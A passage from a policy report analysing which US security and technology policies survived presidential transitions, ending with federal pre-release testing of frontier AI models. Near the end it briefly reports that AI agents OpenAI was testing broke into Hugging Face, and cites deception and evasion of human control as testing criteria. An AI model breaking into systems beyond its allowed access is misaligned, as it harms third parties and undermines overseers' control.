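| The same | 2025 | Amended, 2026, without a review | No | Yes | Yes | No |
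| Nuclear Tomahawk | 2009 | Ended, 2010 to 2013 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New cruise missile (SLCM-N) | 2021 | Kept by Congress after an attempt to cancel it | No: ordered in 2023 | No: office set up in 2024 | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Amended, 2025: earlier deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| W76-2 warhead | 2021 | Kept | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Kept | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
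| B83-1 bomb | 2017 | Kept; planned retirement postponed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2021 | Replaced in part by the B61-13, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing moratorium | 1993 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2001 to 2021, four transitions | Kept | No: legal ban lifted in 1998 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | 2025 | Kept, as of September 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human control of nuclear use | 2025 | Kept | Yes | No | Yes | No |

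## Did a basis in statute protect a policy?

People who want a policy to outlast a president usually try to get it written into law, as Encode did with human control of nuclear weapons. The cases so far only weakly support this approach. The coding tables for the five policy groups contain 74 cases, excluding the 1989 handover between two Republicans and the key recovery condition, which never went through a transition. A policy counts as surviving if it was kept, amended or replaced, and as lost if it was even partly ended or idled.

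| Basis in statute at the transition | Cases | Survived | Lost | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24 | 21 | 3 | 88% |
| Partly | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| No | 40 | 34 | 6 | 85% |

If one more of the 24 cases with a basis in statute had been lost, their survival rate would have fallen below that of the 40 cases without one. The count is rough because some policies appear many times and the cases are not a random sample. Still, a large protective effect should be visible even in a rough count, and there is no sign of one here.

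One reason is that a law can stop working without being repealed. The law establishing the National Space Council, for example, stopped working when presidents stopped convening the council. Presidents and Congress have also left laws unenforced, let them expire and redirected the money meant for them. The count excludes the examples below because they were chosen for what happened to their statutes.

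### Non-enforcement: the TikTok law

TikTok is a video app with about 170 million American users, and its parent company, ByteDance, must follow Chinese laws on cooperating with intelligence services. Trump tried to restrict the app by executive order in August 2020, but courts blocked the restrictions for exceeding his emergency powers, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Biden's officials then negotiated with ByteDance over a security agreement but decided its offer was inadequate.

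In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. From 19 January 2025 the Act banned app stores and hosting companies from distributing or updating TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business. The president could delay the ban once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was a path to a sale, evidence of significant progress and binding agreements in place. Violations carried penalties of up to $5,000 per user, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In theory the penalties could reach $850 billion.

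The Supreme Court upheld the Act on 17 January 2025, without dissent. Three days later, in *Executive Order 14166* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days. He complained that the ban had begun one day before he took office and left him no time to negotiate. He did not certify any progress towards a sale. He later issued four more such orders.

| Signed | Order | Enforcement suspended until |
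|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 14166 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 14258 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 14310 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 14350 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 14352 | 23 January 2026 |

Attorney General Pam Bondi set out the legal argument in letters to Apple, Google and other companies, published as the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). Trump had decided that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. Bondi concluded that the Act was "properly read not to infringe" on his powers in those areas, and that the companies had therefore not broken it. In the letters to Apple and Google, she also "irrevocably" gave up any claims the government might have had against them.

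The law professor Rozenshtein (2025) replies in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that courts read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem only when its wording is ambiguous. The TikTok law was specific, allowing a 90-day extension only under certain conditions. Congress also has its own constitutional power over foreign commerce. He argues that Bondi's reasoning would let a president set aside any trade or sanctions law he found inconvenient. His objection is strong, but no court has ruled on it.

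The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last suspension ran out. Investors took 80.1% of a new American joint venture and ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to The Standard's *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*. Trump had already determined in *Executive Order 14352* (2025) that the plan met the Act's conditions. One of those conditions rules out cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, which critics say ByteDance still owns.

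Congress did little about this. In April 2025 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill extending the deadline, which would have made the delay lawful. Senate Republicans blocked it, according to Capitol Releases. That September, the Republican chair of the House China committee made the first attempt to oversee the negotiations by asking for a briefing, according to PBS's *Rep. John Moolenaar, chair of China panel, demands urgent briefing*. After the sale, Senator Mark Warner called the extensions illegal and asked why investors were reportedly paying the Treasury $10 billion (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Demands Answers on $10 Billion TikTok Deal*, 2026). Four months after the sale, Sen. Ed Markey's office (2026) complained that the new company had disclosed little about its safeguards.

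A second statute, passed in 2022, banned TikTok from government devices, but in July 2026 the Justice Department advised that federal employees could download the app again because of the sale (Cirrone, 2026, *Federal employees can download TikTok on government devices after ByteDance's divestiture*).

The divestiture law went unenforced for a year. It probably still had some effect, since ByteDance might not have sold a majority stake without the threat of a ban. But Trump decided when the law applied and whether the sale satisfied it.

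### Expiry: the information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. It had a ten-year sunset clause and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November in the spending bill that ended a government shutdown, but the extension ran out at the end of January 2026 and the law briefly lapsed again. A third stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, House leaders proposed another short extension (Matishak 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

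Renewing the law has broad support. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to renew it through 2035, banks and utilities have asked for the same, and the Trump administration has repeatedly called for a multi-year renewal. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will not support a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. As chair, Paul decides which bills the committee takes up, and he cancelled a session that was expected to include this one.

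Paul could not have repealed the law alone, but because it had a sunset clause, he only had to prevent a vote. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing so far, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. The law has support from both parties, the White House and industry, but has spent more than a year on short extensions. Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, so it may get its long renewal then.

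### Redirection: the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and $11 billion for chip research. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the Act was a "horrible, horrible thing" and urged the Speaker of the House to get rid of it. Congress declined, and in July it raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. The administration instead changed what the government bought with the Act's money.

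The Trump administration redirected the research money first. Congress had ordered the Commerce Department to set up a national semiconductor technology center with industry, and Biden's officials chose a new non-profit company, Natcast, to run it. They committed billions of dollars to it shortly before leaving office. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department was taking back up to $7.4 billion, arguing that the previous administration had set Natcast up illegally. That December the department agreed to put up to $150 million of the research money into xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking, in return for shares.

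The government also took shares in Intel in return for its grants. Commerce had awarded the company up to $7.86 billion in November 2024, payable as it reached construction milestones, and Intel had received $2.2 billion by the following August. On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares to the government, about 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. That total consisted of $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a related programme to make chips for the military. Officials dropped conditions that would have let the government claim a share of profits or take money back.

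Congress had authorised grants, loans and loan guarantees, but had not mentioned buying shares. Intel warned investors that the deal could lead to lawsuits. Some of the Act's critics on the left liked the result, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a similar condition in 2022. The grant programme continued in a changed form, and the money still went to an American chipmaker. The appropriation required the money to go to chips but left the terms largely to whoever ran the department.

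### The reverse case: export controls without their statute

The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave the Commerce Department its power over exports of civilian goods with military uses. It expired on 20 August 2001. Three days earlier, George W. Bush had signed Executive Order 13222, which declared a national emergency and kept the department's export regulations in force under a general emergency powers law. The Senate passed a replacement for the act that September by 85 votes to 14, but the House never voted on it.

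After the Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, Bush, Obama and Trump kept export controls in force by renewing a national emergency every August until Congress passed the permanent Export Controls Act in 2018. In those 17 years the regulations, including the encryption rules, survived two changes of party in the White House, and exporters applied to the same office for the same licences. The lapse weakened enforcement, because the Commerce Department's investigators lost the police powers the old Act had given them and the Marshals Service had to deputise them. Maximum fines were also low until Congress raised them in 2006 and 2007.

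The information-sharing law has no such fallback. A president can restrict trade under emergency powers, but cannot issue an order protecting one company from being sued by another. Losing a statute therefore does the most harm when a policy depends on something only Congress can grant.

### Does a law create agreement or record it?

Congress tends to codify policies that both parties already accept, as it did with the foreign investment committee in 2007 and the outbound investment programme in 2025. Policies like these might well have survived without a statute, so their survival is little evidence of what the statute did. Thrower found that presidents were less likely to revoke orders citing a recent law, but this could be because the law protected the orders or because both parties already accepted them.

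More useful are the cases in which a president wanted to depart from the law. The results are mixed:

- Neither George W. Bush nor Obama moved satellite exports back to the Commerce Department until Congress allowed it.
- Biden's Pentagon opened an office for the sea-launched nuclear missile that he had tried to cancel, after Congress ordered the programme.
- Obama ended Constellation, but he needed Congress to agree and had to keep the capsule.
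- Trump suspended the TikTok law and rewrote the terms of the CHIPS grants without asking Congress.

The first three cases suggest that statutes do constrain presidents, and that policies based in statute don't survive only because people already agreed on them. But those presidents went back to Congress, and in 2025 Trump did not. How much a statute protects a policy therefore depends partly on whether the president thinks he has to obey it and whether anyone can make him.

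### What a statute does change

A president can stop enforcing a statute but cannot repeal it, as Trump's suspension of the TikTok law shows. The government told the Supreme Court that it has five years to sue over a violation, so it could sue until 2030, a year into the next president's term, over the companies' conduct in 2025. Rozenshtein thinks Bondi's promises would probably not bind a later administration. If the policy had been an executive order, Trump could have revoked it and left his successor nothing to enforce.

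Congress can also decide who may sue to enforce a law. It gave enforcement of the TikTok law to the attorney general alone, so when she declined to act, no rival company or state could sue the app stores. Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors are challenging the suspensions and the sale. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government replied that they had filed too late and that a fall in the value of their shares gave them no right to sue. The case was still pending in November 2026. Executive orders offer even weaker protection, since most contain a standard clause denying anyone a right to enforce them.

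A statute can also pay people, which gives them a reason to defend it. When Trump asked for the CHIPS Act's repeal, chip companies were already building factories with its money, and members of Congress from both parties had those factories in their states. The administration instead took back the funding for Natcast, which was about two years old and had no factories.

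## Did agency ownership, a shared threat or low industry cost predict survival?

Of the four predictors, having an owning agency best separates the policies that survived from those that didn't, though the margin is small and much of it depends on how cases are counted. The five coding tables contain 74 cases. Each case is one policy at one transition, except for four rows that cover several consecutive transitions with the same outcome. Kept, amended and replaced policies again count as survivors. The tables leave out rules for building and testing AI models, so those rules can be used to test the predictors.

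| Policy group | Cases | Survived | Lost | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 7 | 7 | 0 | |
| Foreign investment | 10 | 10 | 0 | |
| Cybersecurity | 25 | 20 | 5 | Critical infrastructure (partly idled), software attestations, central checks on them, White House coordinator, Cyber Safety Review Board |
| Space | 16 | 11 | 5 | Constellation, asteroid mission, Gateway, National Space Council (twice) |
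| Nuclear | 16 | 15 | 1 | Nuclear Tomahawk |
| Total | 74 | 63 | 11 | |

Six of the 11 losses followed the 2025 transition, which accounts for 25 of the cases. The survival rate was 76% in those cases and 90% in the other 49. All 15 cases from 2021 survived. So survival may depend as much on who the new president is as on anything about the policy.

The next table splits the same 74 cases in two for each predictor. "Partly" and "unclear" go with the less favourable score.

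| Predictor | Score at the transition | Survived | Lost | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Yes | 21 | 3 | 88% |
| | Partly or no | 42 | 8 | 84% |
| Owning agency | Yes | 48 | 5 | 91% |
| | Partly or no | 15 | 6 | 71% |
| Shared threat | Yes | 59 | 8 | 88% |
| | Unclear or no | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Industry opposed | No | 58 | 9 | 87% |
| | Unclear or yes | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Shared threat shows the widest gap in survival, but that gap is based on seven cases, compared with 21 for agency ownership. If the 11 losses had been distributed at random, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of six or more being among those 21. This calculation assumes the cases are independent, but they aren't, because eight come from the foreign investment committee.

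Counting each policy once, at its latest transition, leaves 37 policies, of which 27 survived. Of the 28 with an owning agency, 23 survived (82%), compared with four of the nine without one (44%). Nine of the 11 statutes survived (82%), compared with 18 of the 26 other policies (69%). One more loss among the statutes would close most of that gap, but the agency gap would still be wide after two or three more losses among the agency-owned policies.

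### Which combinations failed

| Owning agency | Shared threat | Basis in statute | Cases | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Partly | 10 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 27 | 1 |
| Yes | Unclear or no | Any | 3 | 2 |
| Partly or no | Any | Yes | 9 | 2 |
| Partly or no | Any | Partly or no | 12 | 4 |

Every policy with a statute, an agency and a shared threat survived, including the Space Force, the Cybersecurity Framework and the foreign investment committee since 2021. Of the 27 policies with an agency and a shared threat but no statute, 26 also survived, so the statute seems to have added little. Congress also tends to codify policies that already have support. A third of the policies with neither their own agency nor a full statute failed. Only policies with an agency but no clear shared threat did worse, and there were just three of them.

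Five policies were lost even though an agency owned them. NASA owned three of these, Constellation, the asteroid mission and Gateway, and received other human spaceflight work each time it lost one. The Navy had little wish to keep the nuclear Tomahawk. CISA had reason to defend the critical infrastructure directive, but it was losing nearly a third of its staff. An agency seems to protect a policy when it wants that policy and has the people to run it.

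### Autonomous weapons: an owner and no statute

Three policies outside the 74 help test this. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), although no statute required it.

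Trump's first administration left the directive alone. Biden's reissued it in January 2023, but mainly because the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel each of its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters that the timing was "driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", Breaking Defense reported. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which thought the policy inadequate, also found that the new text did not radically change the old one. The Pentagon and a critic had opposite reasons to stress what was new, so their agreement is good evidence that the directive's function stayed the same.

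The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists the office of the under secretary for policy as its originator, so the directive has always had a clear owner. But it also requires little that the office would resist. Horowitz pointed out that it does not prohibit any particular weapon or cover early research.

That changed on 5 June 2026, when Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum telling the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, though the ten-year rule had already set a slow one. A week later the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to object. Gallego (2026) points out that the current text requires weapons to work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow termination and resist manipulation by an enemy. He feared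 that an update meant to remove barriers to rapid deployment would weaken those requirements and lead to attacks on American troops or civilians. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline fell on 3 September, and public reports don't make clear whether the Pentagon met it.

The directive therefore survived three transitions without a statute. It is now under pressure from the leaders of the agency that owns it. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An owning agency can protect a policy from neglect, but its leaders are presidential appointees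 who can rewrite an agency directive without asking Congress.

Congress has begun to add legal support for the directive, but so far only in a limited way. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, reprinted in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of waivers. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The section does not require the Pentagon to keep the directive's safeguards, and a looser directive would need fewer waivers. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would go further and write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include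 strong limits in the final act.

### Software flaws: a shared process with a weak owner

American agencies regularly find flaws in software that the maker does not know about, known as zero-days. They can tell the maker, who will fix the flaw, or keep quiet and use it to break into foreign computers. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process settles which. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, from a cybersecurity newsletter, sets out the procedure in the original charter of 2010:

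1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which have five days to say how each choice would affect them.
3. If they cannot agree, a board of members from the intelligence, military, police and civilian agencies votes.
4. After a vote to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. After a vote to withhold, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

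Flaws that an agency bought under a confidentiality agreement, or received from some foreign partners, are exempt from review.

No single agency owns the process, and it barely functioned for its first three years. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws in that period, and only its own. So the policy was mostly idle under the president who started it, before any change of president. In 2014 the government revealed that the process existed, after press reports, which officials denied, that the NSA had known about a serious flaw called Heartbleed.

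Trump's first administration rewrote the charter in November 2017 instead of dropping it. The new version, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, put the National Security Council in charge and states that its main focus is the public's interest in cybersecurity. Six months later the administration abolished the post of cyber coordinator, whom the charter had made responsible for the process. By January 2021 the public had not seen any of the promised annual reports. Thompson (2021), in *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter*, wondered whether the charter had ever been more than aspirational. Two 2017 bills that would have written reforms and reporting into law had not passed.

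There is better evidence from Biden's term. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* counts 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time, and the board had withheld the other ten in earlier years but later reversed those decisions. The process was therefore working two transitions after it began and five years after it lost its named official. Only the reporting duty is in statute, and the government neglected it for years. It should have published figures going back to 2018, but the 2023 report was the first to become public. That report doesn't include how many of the flaws the makers had fixed, because the agencies don't collect the number.

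Outsiders can confirm only that the text of the process survived the 2025 transition. The administration can change the process on its own, though it must inform the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a former strategist at CISA, told Zero Day he could imagine the default changing from disclosure to secrecy. In September 2026, *After the Flood* (Daniel 2026) argued that the large number of flaws found by AI requires changes to the process, which implies that it still exists but doesn't show that the board still favours disclosure.

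### Arms sales: an owner, a statute and constant rewriting

Conventional arms transfer policy is an apparent counterexample. Presidents keep rewriting the document that sets its goals, even though Congress gave the president power over arms exports in the Arms Export Control Act and the State Department has a permanent staff to license them. Carter introduced the document in 1977, and no law requires it.

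On 14 March 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's arms transfer policy, which had barred transfers "more likely than not" to contribute to certain atrocities, without replacing it. *Policy Void*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the country had not been without such a policy since 1977. In April Trump brought back his own 2018 policy, and in February 2026 he added an order to it. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that the order puts industrial goals ahead of strategic ones. The order, published by the White House as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, still calls arms transfers a tool of American foreign policy, but the Stimson Center finds only a passing reference to foreign policy in its list of objectives.

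GAO found in 2019 that replacing Obama's policy with Trump's had changed none of the processes for approving arms transfers. The same officials applied the same statutes to the same kinds of request. In the terms of the coding tables, presidents repeatedly replaced the policy, and it survived each time. The part lost in 2025 was Biden's restriction, which the Stimson Center thinks had fallen far short in practice, above all with Israel. Agencies that own a policy preserve its routine work much better than its aims, and the same is true of declared nuclear policy.

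### Did naming China help?

Leaders of both parties had named the danger in 67 of the 74 cases, so the shared threat predictor hardly varies. The test is too easy to meet, since a politician can name a danger without accepting any particular remedy. The three losses without a shared threat were Constellation, the asteroid mission and the National Space Council in 1993, none of which was a response to a foreign danger. The predictor may do little more than separate security policies from space exploration.

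A shared threat would most plausibly have a stronger effect on policies aimed at China, the rival that both parties have named most often since about 2017. Several of these policies did well. Trump kept the outbound investment programme when it was 18 days old, and Congress then codified it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the fiscal 2026 defence act included limits on investing in Chinese technology but did not renew the law on sharing cyber threats.

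But the same act left out the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan proposal to put conditions on American chip companies. Trump suspended the TikTok law for a year. After about six weeks, his administration suspended its own export ownership rule, which fell heavily on Chinese firms. Homeland Security dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board while it was investigating Chinese hackers, and NASA put Gateway on hold during a race to the Moon with China. By contrast, the encryption rules survived five transitions with hardly a mention of China.

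Naming China was neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy to survive. It probably helped in Congress, where members need a reason to vote to restrict business, and the outbound programme is the best example. It gave little protection against a president who wanted a trade deal or saw no need for a particular office.

### Cost and complaint

Taken literally, the count for industry opposition is the opposite of what we would expect if low industry cost helped policies survive. In three cases, companies openly opposed a policy when the presidency changed hands, and the policy survived each time. These were the encryption controls in 1993 and the satellite controls in 2001 and 2009.

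Part of the problem is that trade groups usually win or lose their fights over a policy between transitions. Key escrow imposed a cost on industry from the start, but it was still secret at the 1993 transition, so it scored "no" on opposition. Industry opposition defeated it five years later.

Companies also get policies scaled back before a new president takes office, as they did with the 1988 investment law and the key recovery condition. The next president then inherits a policy that costs industry less and that nobody bothers to oppose, which is why 67 of the 74 cases score "no" on opposition. The coding cannot show whether costly policies would survive, because so few of them reach a transition in their original form.

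When Trump amended Biden's January 2025 cybersecurity order, he mostly changed the clauses that imposed costs on contractors. All the clauses had the same author, date and legal basis, so those factors can't explain why some survived and others didn't. This supports the idea that cost to companies affects survival, but the evidence covers only individual clauses under one administration that disliked regulation.

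The satellite controls were expensive for industry, but they outlasted about fifteen years of complaints because only Congress could change them. A statute may therefore matter most for policies that are expensive for industry. This is a guess from one example, because the satellite controls are the only expensive policy among the 74 cases that Congress had fixed in law.

### Other explanations

New presidents did not consistently target their predecessors' policies. Obama cancelled Bush's Moon programme, and Trump cancelled Obama's asteroid mission. But Biden inherited seven policies in the tables that Trump had started or revived, and he kept six: the rules on offensive cyber operations, Artemis, the Space Force, the National Space Council, space traffic coordination and the W76-2 warhead. He tried to cancel the seventh, the new nuclear cruise missile, but Congress saved it. Trump also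 acted against policies of his own. He proposed retiring the rocket that his Moon programme relied on, tried to defund the space traffic system that his first administration had ordered, and stopped using the National Space Council, which he had revived.

A policy's association with the previous president seems to affect what it is called more than the work done under it. The White House fact sheet on the 2017 vulnerabilities charter tied it to Trump's campaign promise to strengthen cybersecurity, although the process dated from Obama's first term. Trump reversed Biden's arms transfer policy by restoring his own. A policy can survive if a new president relaunches it as his own, but that may not be possible when voters know it by the old president's campaign slogan. None of the 74 was a central issue in a presidential campaign, so the tables can't test this properly.

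Policies built around hardware did not survive more often than those built mostly on paperwork. The two groups with rockets and weapons survived in 26 of 32 cases (81%), and the three paperwork groups in 37 of 42 (88%). Obama could end Constellation because half-built hardware is not a hard-to-reverse outcome. The encryption and investment rules, which involve no hardware, survived every time. Hardware did matter within the nuclear group, where weapons in production were the least likely to be dropped.

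Inattention is a more serious rival explanation. A new administration has perhaps a few hundred senior officials and inherits thousands of documents, most of which stay in force because nobody gets round to them. A scheduled deadline determined when the autonomous weapons directive was revised in 2023. But a president, an agency or Congress amended 19 of the 63 surviving policies and replaced eight, so someone had looked at those 27 and decided to continue them. Presidents also had to renew the emergency behind the cyber sanctions every year. Inattention could explain why many of the other 36, which were left unchanged, survived.

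Neglect can also destroy a policy, as it did with the vulnerabilities process between 2010 and 2013. An owning agency may help mostly by continuing the work while the White House attends to other things. If so, ownership and inattention are complementary explanations for survival, because ownership determines whether a neglected policy continues or stops.

### How far the counts can be trusted

With only eleven losses to divide among four predictors, small changes in coding matter. Counting the partly idled critical infrastructure directive as a survivor would raise the survival rate for policies with a full owner only from 91% to 92%. Also counting the software attestations and the review board as survivors would raise the rate for policies without a full owner from 71% to 81% and remove about half of the gap between the two groups.

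The predictors also overlap. Of the 53 cases with an owning agency, 50 also had a shared threat. That leaves only three cases for judging the effect of ownership without a shared threat, and two of those were NASA programmes that failed. The data therefore can't separate the effect of agency ownership from the effect of being an established security policy that both parties accept.

Agency ownership is also hard to separate from age. Several policies without an owner were new, including the central checks on software, which were four days old. Agencies hire staff for a policy over years, so a policy with its own budget line has usually already survived some challenge.

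The choice of cases is probably the largest weakness. The 15% loss rate is close to the rate at which presidents have historically revoked orders in the term after a change of party, though the tables count lost function, which is a stricter test of survival than revocation. The tables cover policies that people still write about, either because they lasted or because their end caused a row. Directives that agencies quietly stopped following are missing, and classified ones are more likely to be missing than others. The vulnerabilities process could easily have been missing too, because officials acknowledged it only to deny a news report about Heartbleed. Without that denial, its idle years might never have come to light.

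## What became of federal testing of frontier AI models?

Since 2023 the US government has tried several ways to assess the capabilities of frontier models, the AI models at or near the limit of current capability, before the public gets them. Biden ordered companies to report on such models, and Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order asking the same companies to submit their models for review before release. A small office in the Commerce Department, which has had three names in three years, tested models under both presidents.

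These policies are not among the 74 cases, so they can test the four predictors.

### What companies had to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part, which AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, applied to companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. A company that was training a "dual-use foundation model", or planned to, had to tell the government about:

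- its training activities and plans, and how it protected them from theft and sabotage;
- who held the model's weights, and how the company kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model by the harm it could do, such as helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, automating serious cyberattacks, or evading human control by deception. Nobody can check a model for these abilities before it exists, so until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23.

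Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

In 2023 no known model had reached the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at about a fifth of it. Counting operations is practical because a company knows roughly how many it will use before training starts. But the count measures effort, and better training methods let a company get the same ability with fewer operations.

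In January 2024 the Biden administration announced that it was using the Act to compel reports. BIS ran a trial survey, and that September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. BIS did not finalize the rule before Biden left office or afterward. A final rule might have outlasted the order, since Commerce would have had to repeal it separately. But Commerce could have stopped enforcing it, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

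### The institute that the order did not create

Order 14110 told NIST to write guidance on testing AI but did not mention a new institute. Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to do the work. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public reports on the tests, and other frontier companies had no such agreement. Even so, the institute and its British counterpart ran joint tests before release and published the results, according to NIST's list of announcements.

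Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, and the duty to report ended with it. The institute survived because Commerce had created it by its own decision and the companies had signed their agreements voluntarily, so neither arrangement depended on the order.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, which described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025). A week earlier, at an awards ceremony, Lutnick had said companies needed somewhere to go to find out whether a model was safe, adding "we're not going to regulate it". According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, CAISI was to develop tests with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, help American companies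 resist burdensome foreign rules, and work for American dominance of international standards.

MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. His group wanted the institute to survive and had reason to play down what had changed, but the testing agreements support him. They covered two companies under Biden and five under Trump, after CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

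The published work has shifted towards foreign rivals. Most of the single-model assessments CAISI has announced were of Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration test models that federal agencies buy.

### What brought pre-release review back

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software. Hospitals and banks could use it to fix their systems, but attackers could also use it to break in. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the release partly motivated Trump's order.

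Trump had nearly signed a stricter version in May, but he dropped it and signed a replacement on 2 June (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and the signed order allows 30. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had asked for 14 days, and the final text added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's view that the shorter period was a victory for the industry.

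The administration soon used compulsion as well. Later in June it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, a step the Brennan Center called chaotic. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports that Trump then raised the possibility of further controls, and that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for tools to slow development. The break-in came too late to influence the June order, but it preceded the August framework and the September accord.

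### How Order 14409 works

The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Order 14409 cites no particular statute, only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. Its review runs as follows:

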